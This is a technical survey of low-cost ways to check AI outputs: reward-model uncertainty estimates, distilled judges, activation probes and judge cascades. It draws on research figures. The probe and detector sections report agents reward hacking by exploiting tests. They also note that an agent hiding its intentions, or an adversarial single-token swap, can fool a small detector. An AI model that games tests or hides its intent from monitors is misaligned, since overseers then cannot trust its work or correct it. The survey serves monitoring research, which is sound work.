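Suppose z has two entries, λ is 1, and there are 99 comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. With w fixed at 1, a simplification that *RewardUQ* also uses, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. An answer with z = (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1 because the data contain no evidence about the second feature.

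A developer can compute H⁻¹ once, after training. Each new score then needs one multiplication by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes about 34 million operations and 67 megabytes of memory at 32-bit precision. Covering every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model would require a matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore applies the method only to the head, which has about 512 parameters in the paper's test with a 70-million-parameter language model.

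The formula also avoids the sampling error of a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues show that when the uncertainty has a bell-shaped distribution, the appropriate penalty is u²/(2β), where β is the weight of the term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The penalty works only if u matches the real errors. They warn that ordinary preference training makes a match less likely, because it turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label.

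*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula, but builds the matrix M from the features of individual answers instead of differences between answers. Its training method, AdvPO, takes the average features of the model's answers, subtracts the average features of a set of acceptable reference answers, and penalizes the result g by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where b sets the degree of caution. This is milder than penalizing every answer separately, because unusual features that point in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

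### Dropout and low-rank adapters

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. Repeating a calculation with k different selections gives k scores, and their spread again serves as the uncertainty estimate. Each repetition takes a few thousand operations if dropout is applied just before a head that outputs one score, but requires a new pass over the text if dropout is applied in every layer.

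*RewardUQ* tests a version with a cost between these extremes. It uses a language model that has trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x depends on how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the original model:

r(x, y) = c · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Here π is the trained model, π₀ the original, and c a scaling factor. Dropout acts just before the output layer, so the backbone of the trained model runs only once. But the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the output layer has to run for every token with every selection of units. With 20 selections, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this takes about 25 billion operations per answer token, more than the 16 billion an 8-billion-parameter model needs for an ordinary pass.

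Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave each weight matrix W frozen and add the product of two thin matrices, so ensemble member i uses W + BᵢAᵢ. At rank 16, the setting in *RewardUQ*, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, under 1% of the original. Eight members therefore fit in little more memory than one model, but they still need eight passes over the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can become a serious bottleneck in reinforcement learning, where every adapter has to process every sample. Prefix caching doesn't avoid these repeated passes, since each adapter needs its own cache.

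A developer can reduce the number of passes by adapting only the upper layers. If the adapters modify the top fraction f of the layers, k members require compute equivalent to (1 − f) + kf full passes. Eight members with adapters in the top quarter need the equivalent of 2.75 passes.

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) puts the adapters only in the output layer. Its ensemble consists of policies, the models that generate answers, with no reward model. Each policy implies a reward through the log-ratio given above, so differences between the policies' probabilities indicate uncertainty about the reward. To make the members differ, training gives each answer a separate random weight for each member, which imitates training each member on its own sample of the data.

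With 16 members on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a round of training on competition mathematics took 127.1 seconds instead of 118.0, or 7.7% longer. Peak memory rose by 16.8%. Generating answers takes up most of each round, but it took no longer than before because only one member generates each answer. The training step, which runs all the members, took 26% longer. The 26% figure is the better guide for an evaluator that scores finished text with every member. Menet and colleagues found little reason to go beyond eight members, which were already fully diverse and added only 3.6% to the total time.

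The table shows which methods still repeat work over the length of the text.

| Method | What the ensemble repeats | How the extra compute grows with length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or MLP heads, or dropout before a scalar head | A small calculation on one vector | Not at all |
| Bayesian linear head | Nothing (one matrix product replaces the ensemble) | Not at all |
| Adapters in the output layer only | A thin matrix product and the token probabilities, for every answer token | In proportion to length, at a low rate |
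| Dropout before a language model's output layer | The whole output layer, for every answer token | In proportion to length |
| Adapters or dropout in every layer | The whole pass over the text | As fast as for a full ensemble |

### A comparison of four methods

Most studies of these methods test only one. *RewardUQ* uses the same procedure to compare four: 20 MLP heads, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 selections, and a Bayesian linear head. Some of the backbones are general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. *RewardUQ* trains each method on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000), and evaluates it on RewardBench.

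Each method puts an interval around every score, and its width depends on the uncertainty. A ranking of two answers counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The researchers combine confidence and accuracy in one number:

ranking score = CT / (p + 0.2(1 − p)) − CF / ((1 − p) + 0.2p)

Here p is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, CT is the share it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and is confident about half of those. If it is also confident about a tenth of its mistakes, its ranking score is 0.42. If it is confident about half of its mistakes, the score falls to 0.20.

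Accuracy alone can also produce a high score. A model that is right 80% of the time and confident about every pair gets 0.40, even though it gives no warnings. The researchers partly guard against this by favoring well-calibrated settings before ranking them, and they also report the score's components separately.

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but MLP heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian and MLP heads did much better on the Skywork models than on generic Qwen3 models, because they leave the backbone frozen and can use only the features it already provides. The LoRA and dropout methods did better than these heads on generic Qwen3, because they also train the rest of the network. Most earlier studies started from generic models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they could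 have gained from a backbone already trained as a reward model.

Gains in the ranking score shrank as the backbones grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The intervals became much less reliable with MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, possibly because of overfitting.

These results favor spending compute once on a well-trained backbone over running extra passes on every output. But the researchers tested LoRA and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters, because larger models would have taken too much compute, so we don't know whether the extra passes are worth their compute at larger sizes. They also tested on fixed pairs and ran no reinforcement learning, which steers the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

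### Blind spots in the shared features

Heads on one backbone can't detect anything its features don't capture, however many heads there are. The Bayesian formula has the same limit, because it gives two answers with the same z the same uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues write that the heads in their own design "share every nonlinearity" and differ only in how they use the same features. Adapters in every layer might detect a difference that the original backbone fails to represent, because they change the features. The problem therefore most affects the methods whose extra computation doesn't grow with answer length.

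Zhang and colleagues reply that most of the uncertainty should usually lie in the head, because it learns from a much smaller set of preferences, while the backbone has learned general features from a huge amount of text. They cite earlier experiments in which retraining only the last layer made networks much less reliant on misleading cues.

Zhang and colleagues tested their estimate by training a language model against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and measuring real quality with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the two rewards grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five didn't fix this. They then trained language models with the same kind of penalty but different sources of uncertainty. When GPT-4 and human annotators compared the summaries,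 the last-layer version won 64% of the time and the small ensemble 26%. On dialogue the figures were 39.5% and 31%.

Each model in the ensemble was less than half the size of the single reward model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller models captured preferences less well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that one large backbone beats several small ones than that the last-layer formula beats disagreement among equally good models. The gold model also came from the same LLaMA family as the reward model, so the evaluation would have missed any error the two shared.

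More recently, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a single calibrated model with ensembles and dropout in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their model's head predicts quantiles of the rating an answer would get, and the median serves as the reward. They use held-out examples to calculate how wide the interval between quantiles must be to contain 90% of the actual ratings. Answers with wide intervals then get less weight in training.

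They evaluated each method on the half of the test answers about which it was most certain. Their model explained 54% of the variation in ratings on the HelpSteer dataset, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while a deep ensemble explained 40%, 63% and 88%.

This only partly answers the objection. All methods started from the same reward model, so the test doesn't show what an ensemble with different pretrained features could add. The width of a quantile interval mainly reflects how much the ratings of similar answers vary. This variation is noise rather than epistemic uncertainty, so an unfamiliar answer can still get a narrow interval. The 90% guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out examples, which tends to stop being true during reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their experiments measure only how well the model predicts ratings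 and don't include reinforcement learning.

Banerjee and colleagues tested a shared backbone in reinforcement learning. They put 20 linear heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained the heads and backbone together, and used them to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each run, one head supplied the reward and the other 19 supplied the variance. The method takes the difference between each answer's reward and a weighted average, then divides it by the variance, so uncertain rewards have less influence. They used a separate gold model to check whether training had made the language model worse.

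With the plain reward, this happened in 28 to 64% of cases, depending on how far the language model could move from its starting point. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, the rule that Coste's group had favored, barely helped (27 to 62%). Dividing by the variance reduced the risk to 5 to 7%. On a smaller language model, Pythia-1.4B, there was almost no benefit under the tightest limits on movement, but under the loosest the risk fell from 38% to 25%.

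Disagreement among heads on one backbone can therefore be a useful warning, at least when the reward model is poor. On average, the heads were right on only 58.6% of held-out comparisons. The experiment had no ensemble with separate backbones, so it doesn't measure how much of the warning is lost by sharing one. Menet and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between their ensemble's variance and its squared error on molecule design, but they caution that sharing the backbone may make the estimate less accurate than a standard ensemble's. None of these studies compares heads on one backbone with separately pretrained models of the same size, which would be the most direct test of the objection.

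### The length of the tested outputs

None of these studies shows that the uncertainty estimates stay accurate on long outputs. *RewardUQ* excluded every example in which the prompt and an answer together exceeded 2,048 tokens. Banerjee and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens in the tests where they could compute the best possible result exactly. Zhang and colleagues used dialogue and short summaries. Menet and colleagues used mathematics and coding tasks, which can require long answers, but the reward came from checking the final answer or running the code. They left tasks with a reward at every step to future work, because the constant that cancels out for a whole answer changes from step to step in those tasks.

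Length could weaken the estimates because the feature vector z doesn't grow with the text. If z has 4,096 entries, that is about eight per token for a 500-token answer, but only one for every 49 tokens of a 200,000-token trajectory. A single harmful step in the middle may leave little trace in the features at the end. The matrix H also comes from short examples, so long texts may all look unfamiliar. The uncertainty would then be high for good and bad trajectories alike and no longer help a developer tell them apart.

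## The case for distilled judges and activation probes

An ensemble with a shared backbone avoids repeated passes over a text but still needs one pass through a large model. Distillation replaces that large model with a smaller one. An activation probe can avoid the extra pass altogether because it uses the internal representations that the model that wrote the text has already computed for every token.

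### Training a small judge on a large one's verdicts

Distillation starts with a collection of outputs similar to those the developer will later need to check. The large judge, or teacher, assesses each one, and the small model, or student, trains on those verdicts in place of human labels. Let t be the teacher's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or a probability in between) and q the student's probability of a pass. Training minimises the average of

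−[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)]

which is lowest when q equals t. For reward models the labels can carry more detail. *RM-Distiller* (2026) combines two losses: one makes the student match how much better the teacher rates one answer than another, and the other ties the student's backbone to the way the teacher generates text, which keeps its features from degrading. The first loss keeps the strength of each preference, which ordinary preference training discards.

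*How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well language models write how-to instructions, distilled a judge from GPT-5 to look for failures in those instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. GPT-5 cost about $15 per 7,000 examples, and at that rate the training verdicts cost about $156. The distilled judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a separate set of examples and with the majority of human annotators on 80.5%.

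Labels for long outputs are much more expensive. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, a panel of three judges would cost about $440 to read 73,000 answers of 500 tokens, and about $175,000 to read 73,000 trajectories of 200,000 tokens. Distilling a judge for trajectories therefore makes sense only for a developer who will check very many trajectories or can manage with far fewer labels.

A distilled judge can save money by skipping the written reasoning, but on long outputs almost all of its savings have to come from being a smaller model. If an Opus 5.5 judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, those tokens make up 91% of the cost of judging a 500-token answer but only 2% of the cost of judging a 200,000-token trajectory.

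The saving from distillation shrinks somewhat as outputs get longer. According to the formula for reading compute, an 8-billion-parameter student uses 8.7 times less compute than a 70-billion-parameter teacher on 500 tokens, but only 5.9 times less on 200,000, because attention takes up a larger share of the smaller model's compute. The student still has to read the whole output, so distillation reduces the compute needed, but that compute still grows with length.

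### Savings and accuracy in practice

Distilling a judge can make grading much cheaper. *SAGE* (2026) distilled OpenAI's o3 into an 8-billion-parameter student that grades search results. A verdict from o3 costs 92 times as much as one from the student, and a human verdict costs at least 154 times as much. The student grades tens of millions of results a day, so the developers can test each change to the search engine on replayed traffic before launching it.

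In reinforcement learning, a smaller judge can speed up the whole training run. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to verify claims by asking questions about them. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, a run took 120 hours on two GPUs, one of which only hosted the judge. Eight specially trained judges of 400 million parameters each fitted on the same GPU as the model in training, and the run took 48 hours. Total compute fell from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus a one-time 24 GPU-hours to train the small judges. The model trained with the small judges was 85.8% accurate, compared with 86.3% for the one trained with the large judge, and scored about one point lower on each of two benchmarks unlike the training data. These scores measure the trained model's performance, so they already include any harm from weaker supervision on this task.

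Small models without such training are a riskier replacement. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) compared panels of five frontier judges with panels of five compact ones. The compact panels cut the cost of checking one criterion by about 97%, from 6.4 cents to 0.19 cents. Most of the saving came from the price per token, which was about 13 times lower, though they also used 2.5 times fewer tokens. But the two kinds of panel disagreed too often to be interchangeable. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that no single model did well at every kind of evaluation, so a developer has to test a candidate on the task at hand.

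A developer can also combine several small fine-tuned judges. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), which evaluates answers about contracts, a jury of fine-tuned models performed best, but after considering cost, the researchers preferred fine-tuning with an enlarged training set.

Some recent judges write no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which read an output with a list of criteria and return a probability for each permitted answer. One, Perplexity's Decider, is a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled an undisclosed share of its 626,000 training examples, so Decider is partly a distilled judge. The other is Jev, and its developer, TypeSafe, doesn't disclose what it was trained on.

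The researchers compared both with fast, lower-priced LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The LLM judges cost 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider, depending on the judge and on whether it judged the criteria one at a time. In the main test, the Decider was significantly more accurate in 8 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 5. These ratios compare prices, which can differ a lot from the compute a vendor uses. The texts were also short. On the panels that used graded scales, the longest had 1,114 words.

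The decision models made much the same mistakes as the LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong answers as each decision model on its most confident errors. The answers matched on 96.0% of these errors for Jev and 86.5% for the Decider, compared with about 50% and 48% if the errors had been independent. A decision model can therefore be a good replacement for an LLM judge and still add little as a second opinion. The main exception was a set of essays by English learners, where the Decider matched the human grade 47% of the time and the LLM judges 14 to 30%. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain that result.

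### What happens to the disagreement

Distilling an ensemble or a panel into one student removes the cost of running k evaluators. It also removes the disagreement among them, which was the reason for having several. Suppose member i gives an output a probability pᵢ of being acceptable, and the student trains on every member's verdict in turn. The average loss is

(1/k) Σ −[pᵢ log q + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − q)] = −[p̄ log q + (1 − p̄) log(1 − q)]

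where p̄ is the mean of the members' probabilities. The individual verdicts drop out, and only their mean affects the training. The student learns to answer 50% whether two members both say 50% or one says 90% and the other 10%.

A developer who wants to keep that warning has to train the student to predict it separately. The student can have a second output that predicts the variance of the members' verdicts (0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second), or it can have a separate output for each member. Either option adds almost no compute when the student runs. The developer has already generated the individual verdicts, and only has to store them instead of their average.

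The predicted disagreement is probably least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, where a warning matters most. The student produces a single estimate of how much the ensemble members would disagree, and for unfamiliar outputs it has to extrapolate that estimate from its training data.

Training several students and comparing them doesn't solve this. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) prove that when the teacher and students are all ordinary linear regressions, students trained on different random samples of the teacher's predictions all end up identical to it. They agree however wrong the teacher is, because its predictions contain no information about its own uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, neural-network students did differ from each other, but with small samples they differed less than students trained on the original data.

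Cui and Pei also distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into a smaller version that answers biomedical questions. Students trained on one sampled answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. With five answers per question, the students' variability tracked the teacher's more closely but still weakly, as the share of variation explained rose from 7% to 14%. In simple classification tasks, students kept nearly all of the teacher's spread of probabilities even when they trained only on its top choice. A student can therefore reproduce its teacher's overall uncertainty, but we can't tell from that whether the uncertainty comes from a hard case or from disagreement among the ensemble's members.

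### A very small detector of reward hacking

A detector for a single kind of failure can be far smaller than a general judge. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter encoder (a network that turns text into a vector) on a laptop in 15 hours. It takes as input the records of agents working on command-line tasks in the Terminal-Wrench benchmark, where an agent can earn the reward by exploiting the test instead of doing the work.

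The labels come from the benchmark and not from a judge. Each trajectory τ has three yes-or-no flags, which form a vector R: whether the agent got the reward, whether it hacked the test, and whether its instructions told it to. The encoder f maps each trajectory to a point on a sphere of radius 1, and training minimises the average over pairs of

(‖f(τᵢ) − f(τⱼ)‖ − (2/3) · number of flags on which Rᵢ and Rⱼ differ)²

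Trajectories with the same flags move closer together, while those that differ on two flags approach a distance of 4/3 from each other. A logistic regression on the 128-dimensional embedding then estimates the probability of a hack.

The standard measure of such a detector is the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On 442 test trajectories, the encoder's AUC was 0.9650, and GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, got 0.9510. The encoder had the advantage of training on other tasks from the same benchmark, with the same three agent models. Its AUC on the full set of 690 test trajectories was 0.9467. Belenky and colleagues excluded the other 248 from the judge's evaluation because the judge rated most of them as highly suspicious. Those trajectories came from agents that were told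 to hack but did not.

Much of the signal comes from what the agents write about their plans. The table shows the results without that text, alongside the benchmark's published results for LLM judges. "Caught" is the share of hacks detected when the detector flags 5% of harmless cases.

| Detector's input | Encoder: AUC | Encoder: caught | LLM judges: AUC | LLM judges: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
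| Reasoning and actions | 0.9467 | 83% | 0.9474 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.6213 | 9% | 0.9168 | 44% |
| Actions only, with an encoder trained on such records | 0.7631 | 23% | – | – |

Without the agent's reasoning, the judges lose some accuracy and the encoder loses most of its accuracy. Retraining the encoder on actions alone recovers only part of that loss. An agent that hides its intentions would therefore get past the encoder much more easily than past a large judge. When Belenky and colleagues had Claude Haiku rewrite the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral language, the encoder still flagged 23. But they also built artificial token sequences in which swapping a single token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%.

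They estimate that the encoder costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much as the judge, with a plausible range from a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth. This estimate compares the list price of a GPT-5.4 call, about one cent, with the price of the electricity a laptop uses in a tenth of a second. It overstates the encoder's advantage because the list price also covers hardware, staff and profit. Counting operations gives a more cautious estimate, in which an 8-billion-parameter evaluator reading 10,000 tokens needs somewhat more than a thousand times the encoder's compute. Part of that gap exists because the encoder reads at most 4,096 tokens, so its compute stops growing beyond that length, but it misses anything that comes later.

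### How an activation probe works

The encoder still has to read the text itself. An activation probe avoids even that by using work the monitored model has already done. As a language model processes token t, each layer produces a vector of activations hₜ, which represents the token in its context. A linear probe takes this vector from one layer and computes

sₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. To train it, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, and fits w and b. The model itself doesn't change.

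A probe reading a vector of 4,096 entries performs about 8,000 operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion to produce the token. Over a 200,000-token trajectory, the probe performs about 1.6 billion operations, a tenth of what the model needs for a single token. The probe's work grows with length, but never faster than the generator's, so its share of the compute stays negligible. A developer could run dozens of probes for different kinds of harm with little extra compute, though all of them would miss anything that the activations they read don't represent.

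Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of which tried to get information about biological weapons. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of inference by about 25%. Their best probes detected harmful prompts about as well as separate classifiers that add 2% to 9% to that cost. They assume the cheapest probes add 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the model's real architecture is confidential.

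They also tried a method between a probe and a full classifier, retraining only the last layer of the large model and reusing everything below it. This slightly outperformed the separate classifier that adds 25% overhead, with an assumed overhead of about 4%. The comparison covers only prompts, not the model's output, and none of the attackers whose prompts they used was trying to evade these particular detectors.

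### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives a score for every token, and the developer needs one verdict for the whole text. The obvious method is to average over all tokens, but on long texts a short harmful passage then disappears. If 20 tokens out of 200,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0001. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

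EMAₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · EMAₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value this moving average reaches in the text. In the example, the average rises very close to 1 by the end of the 20 tokens, while a single token that scored 1 would raise it only to 0.5. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. Using the moving average instead raised performance well above that level, with the same weights and almost the same computation.

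A third method appends a question to the text, asking whether it contains harmful information, and reads the activations at the question's last token. This was about as accurate as the moving average, but the model has to process the added question, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate adds 3% overhead.

The best rule for combining token scores depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tested probes for recognising conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user. Using the highest token score, the last token's score or the highest rolling average worked less well, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation and not on a few words. Two other designs did better. One gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and has a setting that moves the result gradually between the average and the maximum. The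 other, attention pooling, learns which tokens to weight. The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, close to that of LLM monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a million times less computation.

Long outputs make this choice harder. With a rule based on the peak score, false alarms become more likely as the text grows. If a harmless stretch of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the stretches are independent, a harmless trajectory of 200 such stretches has an 18% chance. Averaging avoids these false alarms but misses short harmful passages. A developer who calibrates a threshold on short texts can't assume it will work for long ones.

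### Who can use a probe

Probes require access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own model has that access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A customer who uses a model through an API sees only text, but can feed that text to a second, open model and probe that model's activations. This requires running the second model over the whole output, but it can still be worthwhile. The probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier worked this way and took about a tenth as long as a judge that generates text.

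Computing probe scores as the tokens appear is much easier than storing the activations and scoring them later. At two bytes per entry, one layer's activations for a 200,000-token trajectory fill about 1.6 gigabytes. Scoring during the run also lets the developer stop an agent in the middle of a task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below three layers of model-based review and investigation.

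### Goodfire's monitors

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, applies probes to reward hacking by agents. It describes a direction in the activations of open-weight models that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers found the direction using two groups of simple synthetic code examples, subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later in an imperceptible signal.

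These passages are unrelated to the code examples, which suggests that the direction captures a general idea of gaming a measure. According to Goodfire, the probes also catch cases that LLM monitors miss when reading an agent's reasoning. If so, probes could partly make up for the weakness that Belenky and colleagues found in their encoder, because an agent's activations can reflect intentions that it leaves out of the text.

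The company considers a second LLM too slow and expensive for monitoring agents at scale, and presents its probes as a way to watch every training run in real time. It has a commercial interest in that comparison. Its researchers tested three leading open-weight models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, counting behavior such as reasoning about hidden tests or copying a solution from memory. When hacking is that common, most of a good probe's alarms are real. For rarer kinds of harm, the false-positive rate matters at least as much as the price. Suppose a probe catches 90% of malicious sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones, and one session in a thousand is malicious. A million sessions then produce 900 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 is real.

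## The case for calling expensive judges only when needed

A probe that flags 5% of harmless sessions raises far too many alarms for people to investigate, but a strong LLM judge could review them. The cost of such a cascade depends mostly on how many outputs the cheap check sends to the strong judge.

### Average cost and missed cases

If the cheap check costs c₁ per output, the strong judge costs c₂, and a share p of outputs goes on to the strong judge, the average cost per output is

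c₁ + p·c₂

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 100 and p = 5%, the average is 6, compared with 100 if the strong judge checks everything. Halving c₁ would save only 0.5, while halving p would save 2.5. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for rogue agents, the first check matches fixed text patterns and uses almost no compute. The cascade still saves only 74%, because about 26% of the agents' steps go on to an LLM judge.

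Both costs rise with the length of the output, so the percentage saved stays about the same as long as p does. The formula overstates the savings for agents judged step by step, because a judge needs the history to assess even a single step. Suppose a cheap check sends every twentieth step of the earlier 200-step trajectory to one strong judge. Judging all 200 steps costs $4.98 at Opus 5.5 prices with caching, and 5% of that is $0.25. Judging only the selected steps actually costs $1.18, because the judge still has to read all 200,000 tokens once.

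A cascade also misses every bad output that the cheap check lets through. If the cheap check catches 93% of bad outputs and the strong judge catches 90%, together they catch 0.93 × 0.90, or about 84%, if their misses are independent. The total is higher if they tend to miss the same cases, but it can't exceed the 90% that the strong judge catches alone. Running both on every output and acting on a flag from either would catch 99.3% if misses are independent, but that costs 101 per output and adds the false alarms of both.

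### Harmless cases and the size of the bill

At the earlier probe example's base rate of one bad case in a thousand, a million trajectories include 1,000 bad ones. A cheap check that catches 93% of these and flags 5% of the harmless ones sends 930 bad and 49,950 harmless trajectories to the strong judge. The table shows how the total cost changes with the false-positive rate if the check still catches 93% of the bad trajectories.

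| False-positive rate | Harmless cases sent on | Bad cases sent on | Share of sent cases that are bad | Average cost per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,800 | 930 | 0.5% | 21.1 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 930 | 1.8% | 6.1 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 930 | 8.5% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 930 | 48% | 1.2 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the average cost depends little on how many trajectories are bad. If ten times as many were bad, it would rise only from 6.1 to 6.9. Similarly, *StepShield* reports that the share of steps sent to the LLM judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the share of rogue trajectories rose from 1% to 20%.

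A developer can lower the false-positive rate by setting a stricter threshold, but the check will then miss more bad cases. The developer needs a better check to move down the table without missing more bad cases.

The strong judge makes the alarms much more useful. If it catches 90% of the bad cases sent to it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 840 real alarms and 2,500 false ones remain. One alarm in four is then real, compared with one in 55 after the first check alone.

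### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Another kind of cascade accepts the low-compute check's verdict, good or bad, whenever the check's confidence is high, and sends only the uncertain cases to the strong judge. It can be more accurate than the strong judge alone, because the check is sometimes right where the strong judge is wrong.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a cascade for reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,800 comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because it scores the pair and not each answer, the arbitrary offset in ordinary reward scores disappears. Its uncertainty is

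u = √(1 + λ·φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a vector computed from the backbone's features, Σ plays the same role as H⁻¹ in the Bayesian head described earlier, and λ sets the scale. The formula measures epistemic uncertainty, so two equally good answers of a familiar kind do not trigger a call to the judge. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RM-Bench is harder than RewardBench, with subtle errors and misleading differences in style.

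| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy with the most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy with random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

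On RewardBench, 42.5% of the calls gave 86% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1 offers over the small model. On RM-Bench, a similar share gave 69%. The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. When 24% of the RewardBench pairs went to the judge, the run took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. The small model accounted for 107 seconds of each run. In the cost formula, c₂ should therefore be the cost of judging the cases sent to the judge, which can be well above the average for all cases.

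The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the cascade to train a language model on about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the model had a win rate of 28.1% after training without the judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of comparisons. Sending the judge about as many comparisons chosen at random gave 28.5%. These differences may partly be noise, since sending 6% at random gave only 26.5%, less than sending none. No run had the judge decide every comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the possible gain the cascade captured. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of answers, since four answers to a prompt make six pairs and eight make 28.

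In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade with more recent models. Jev, the decision model described in the previous section, judges each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict stands if the average probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra decides. The researchers chose the threshold on 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. The cascade sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. It was 93.4% accurate and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone, which was 92.5% accurate. Jev's own calls cost very little, so the cost was above 31% mainly because the uncertain pairs were again more expensive to judge than average.

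The share sent on depended heavily on the task. It was 25% on RewardBench and 65% on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers to hard questions. In a live test on 570 new pairs of that kind, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly but sent on 74%, so it saved only a quarter of the fee. Jev does well when the verdict is apparent from the text, but falls behind when the judge has to work out a result, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

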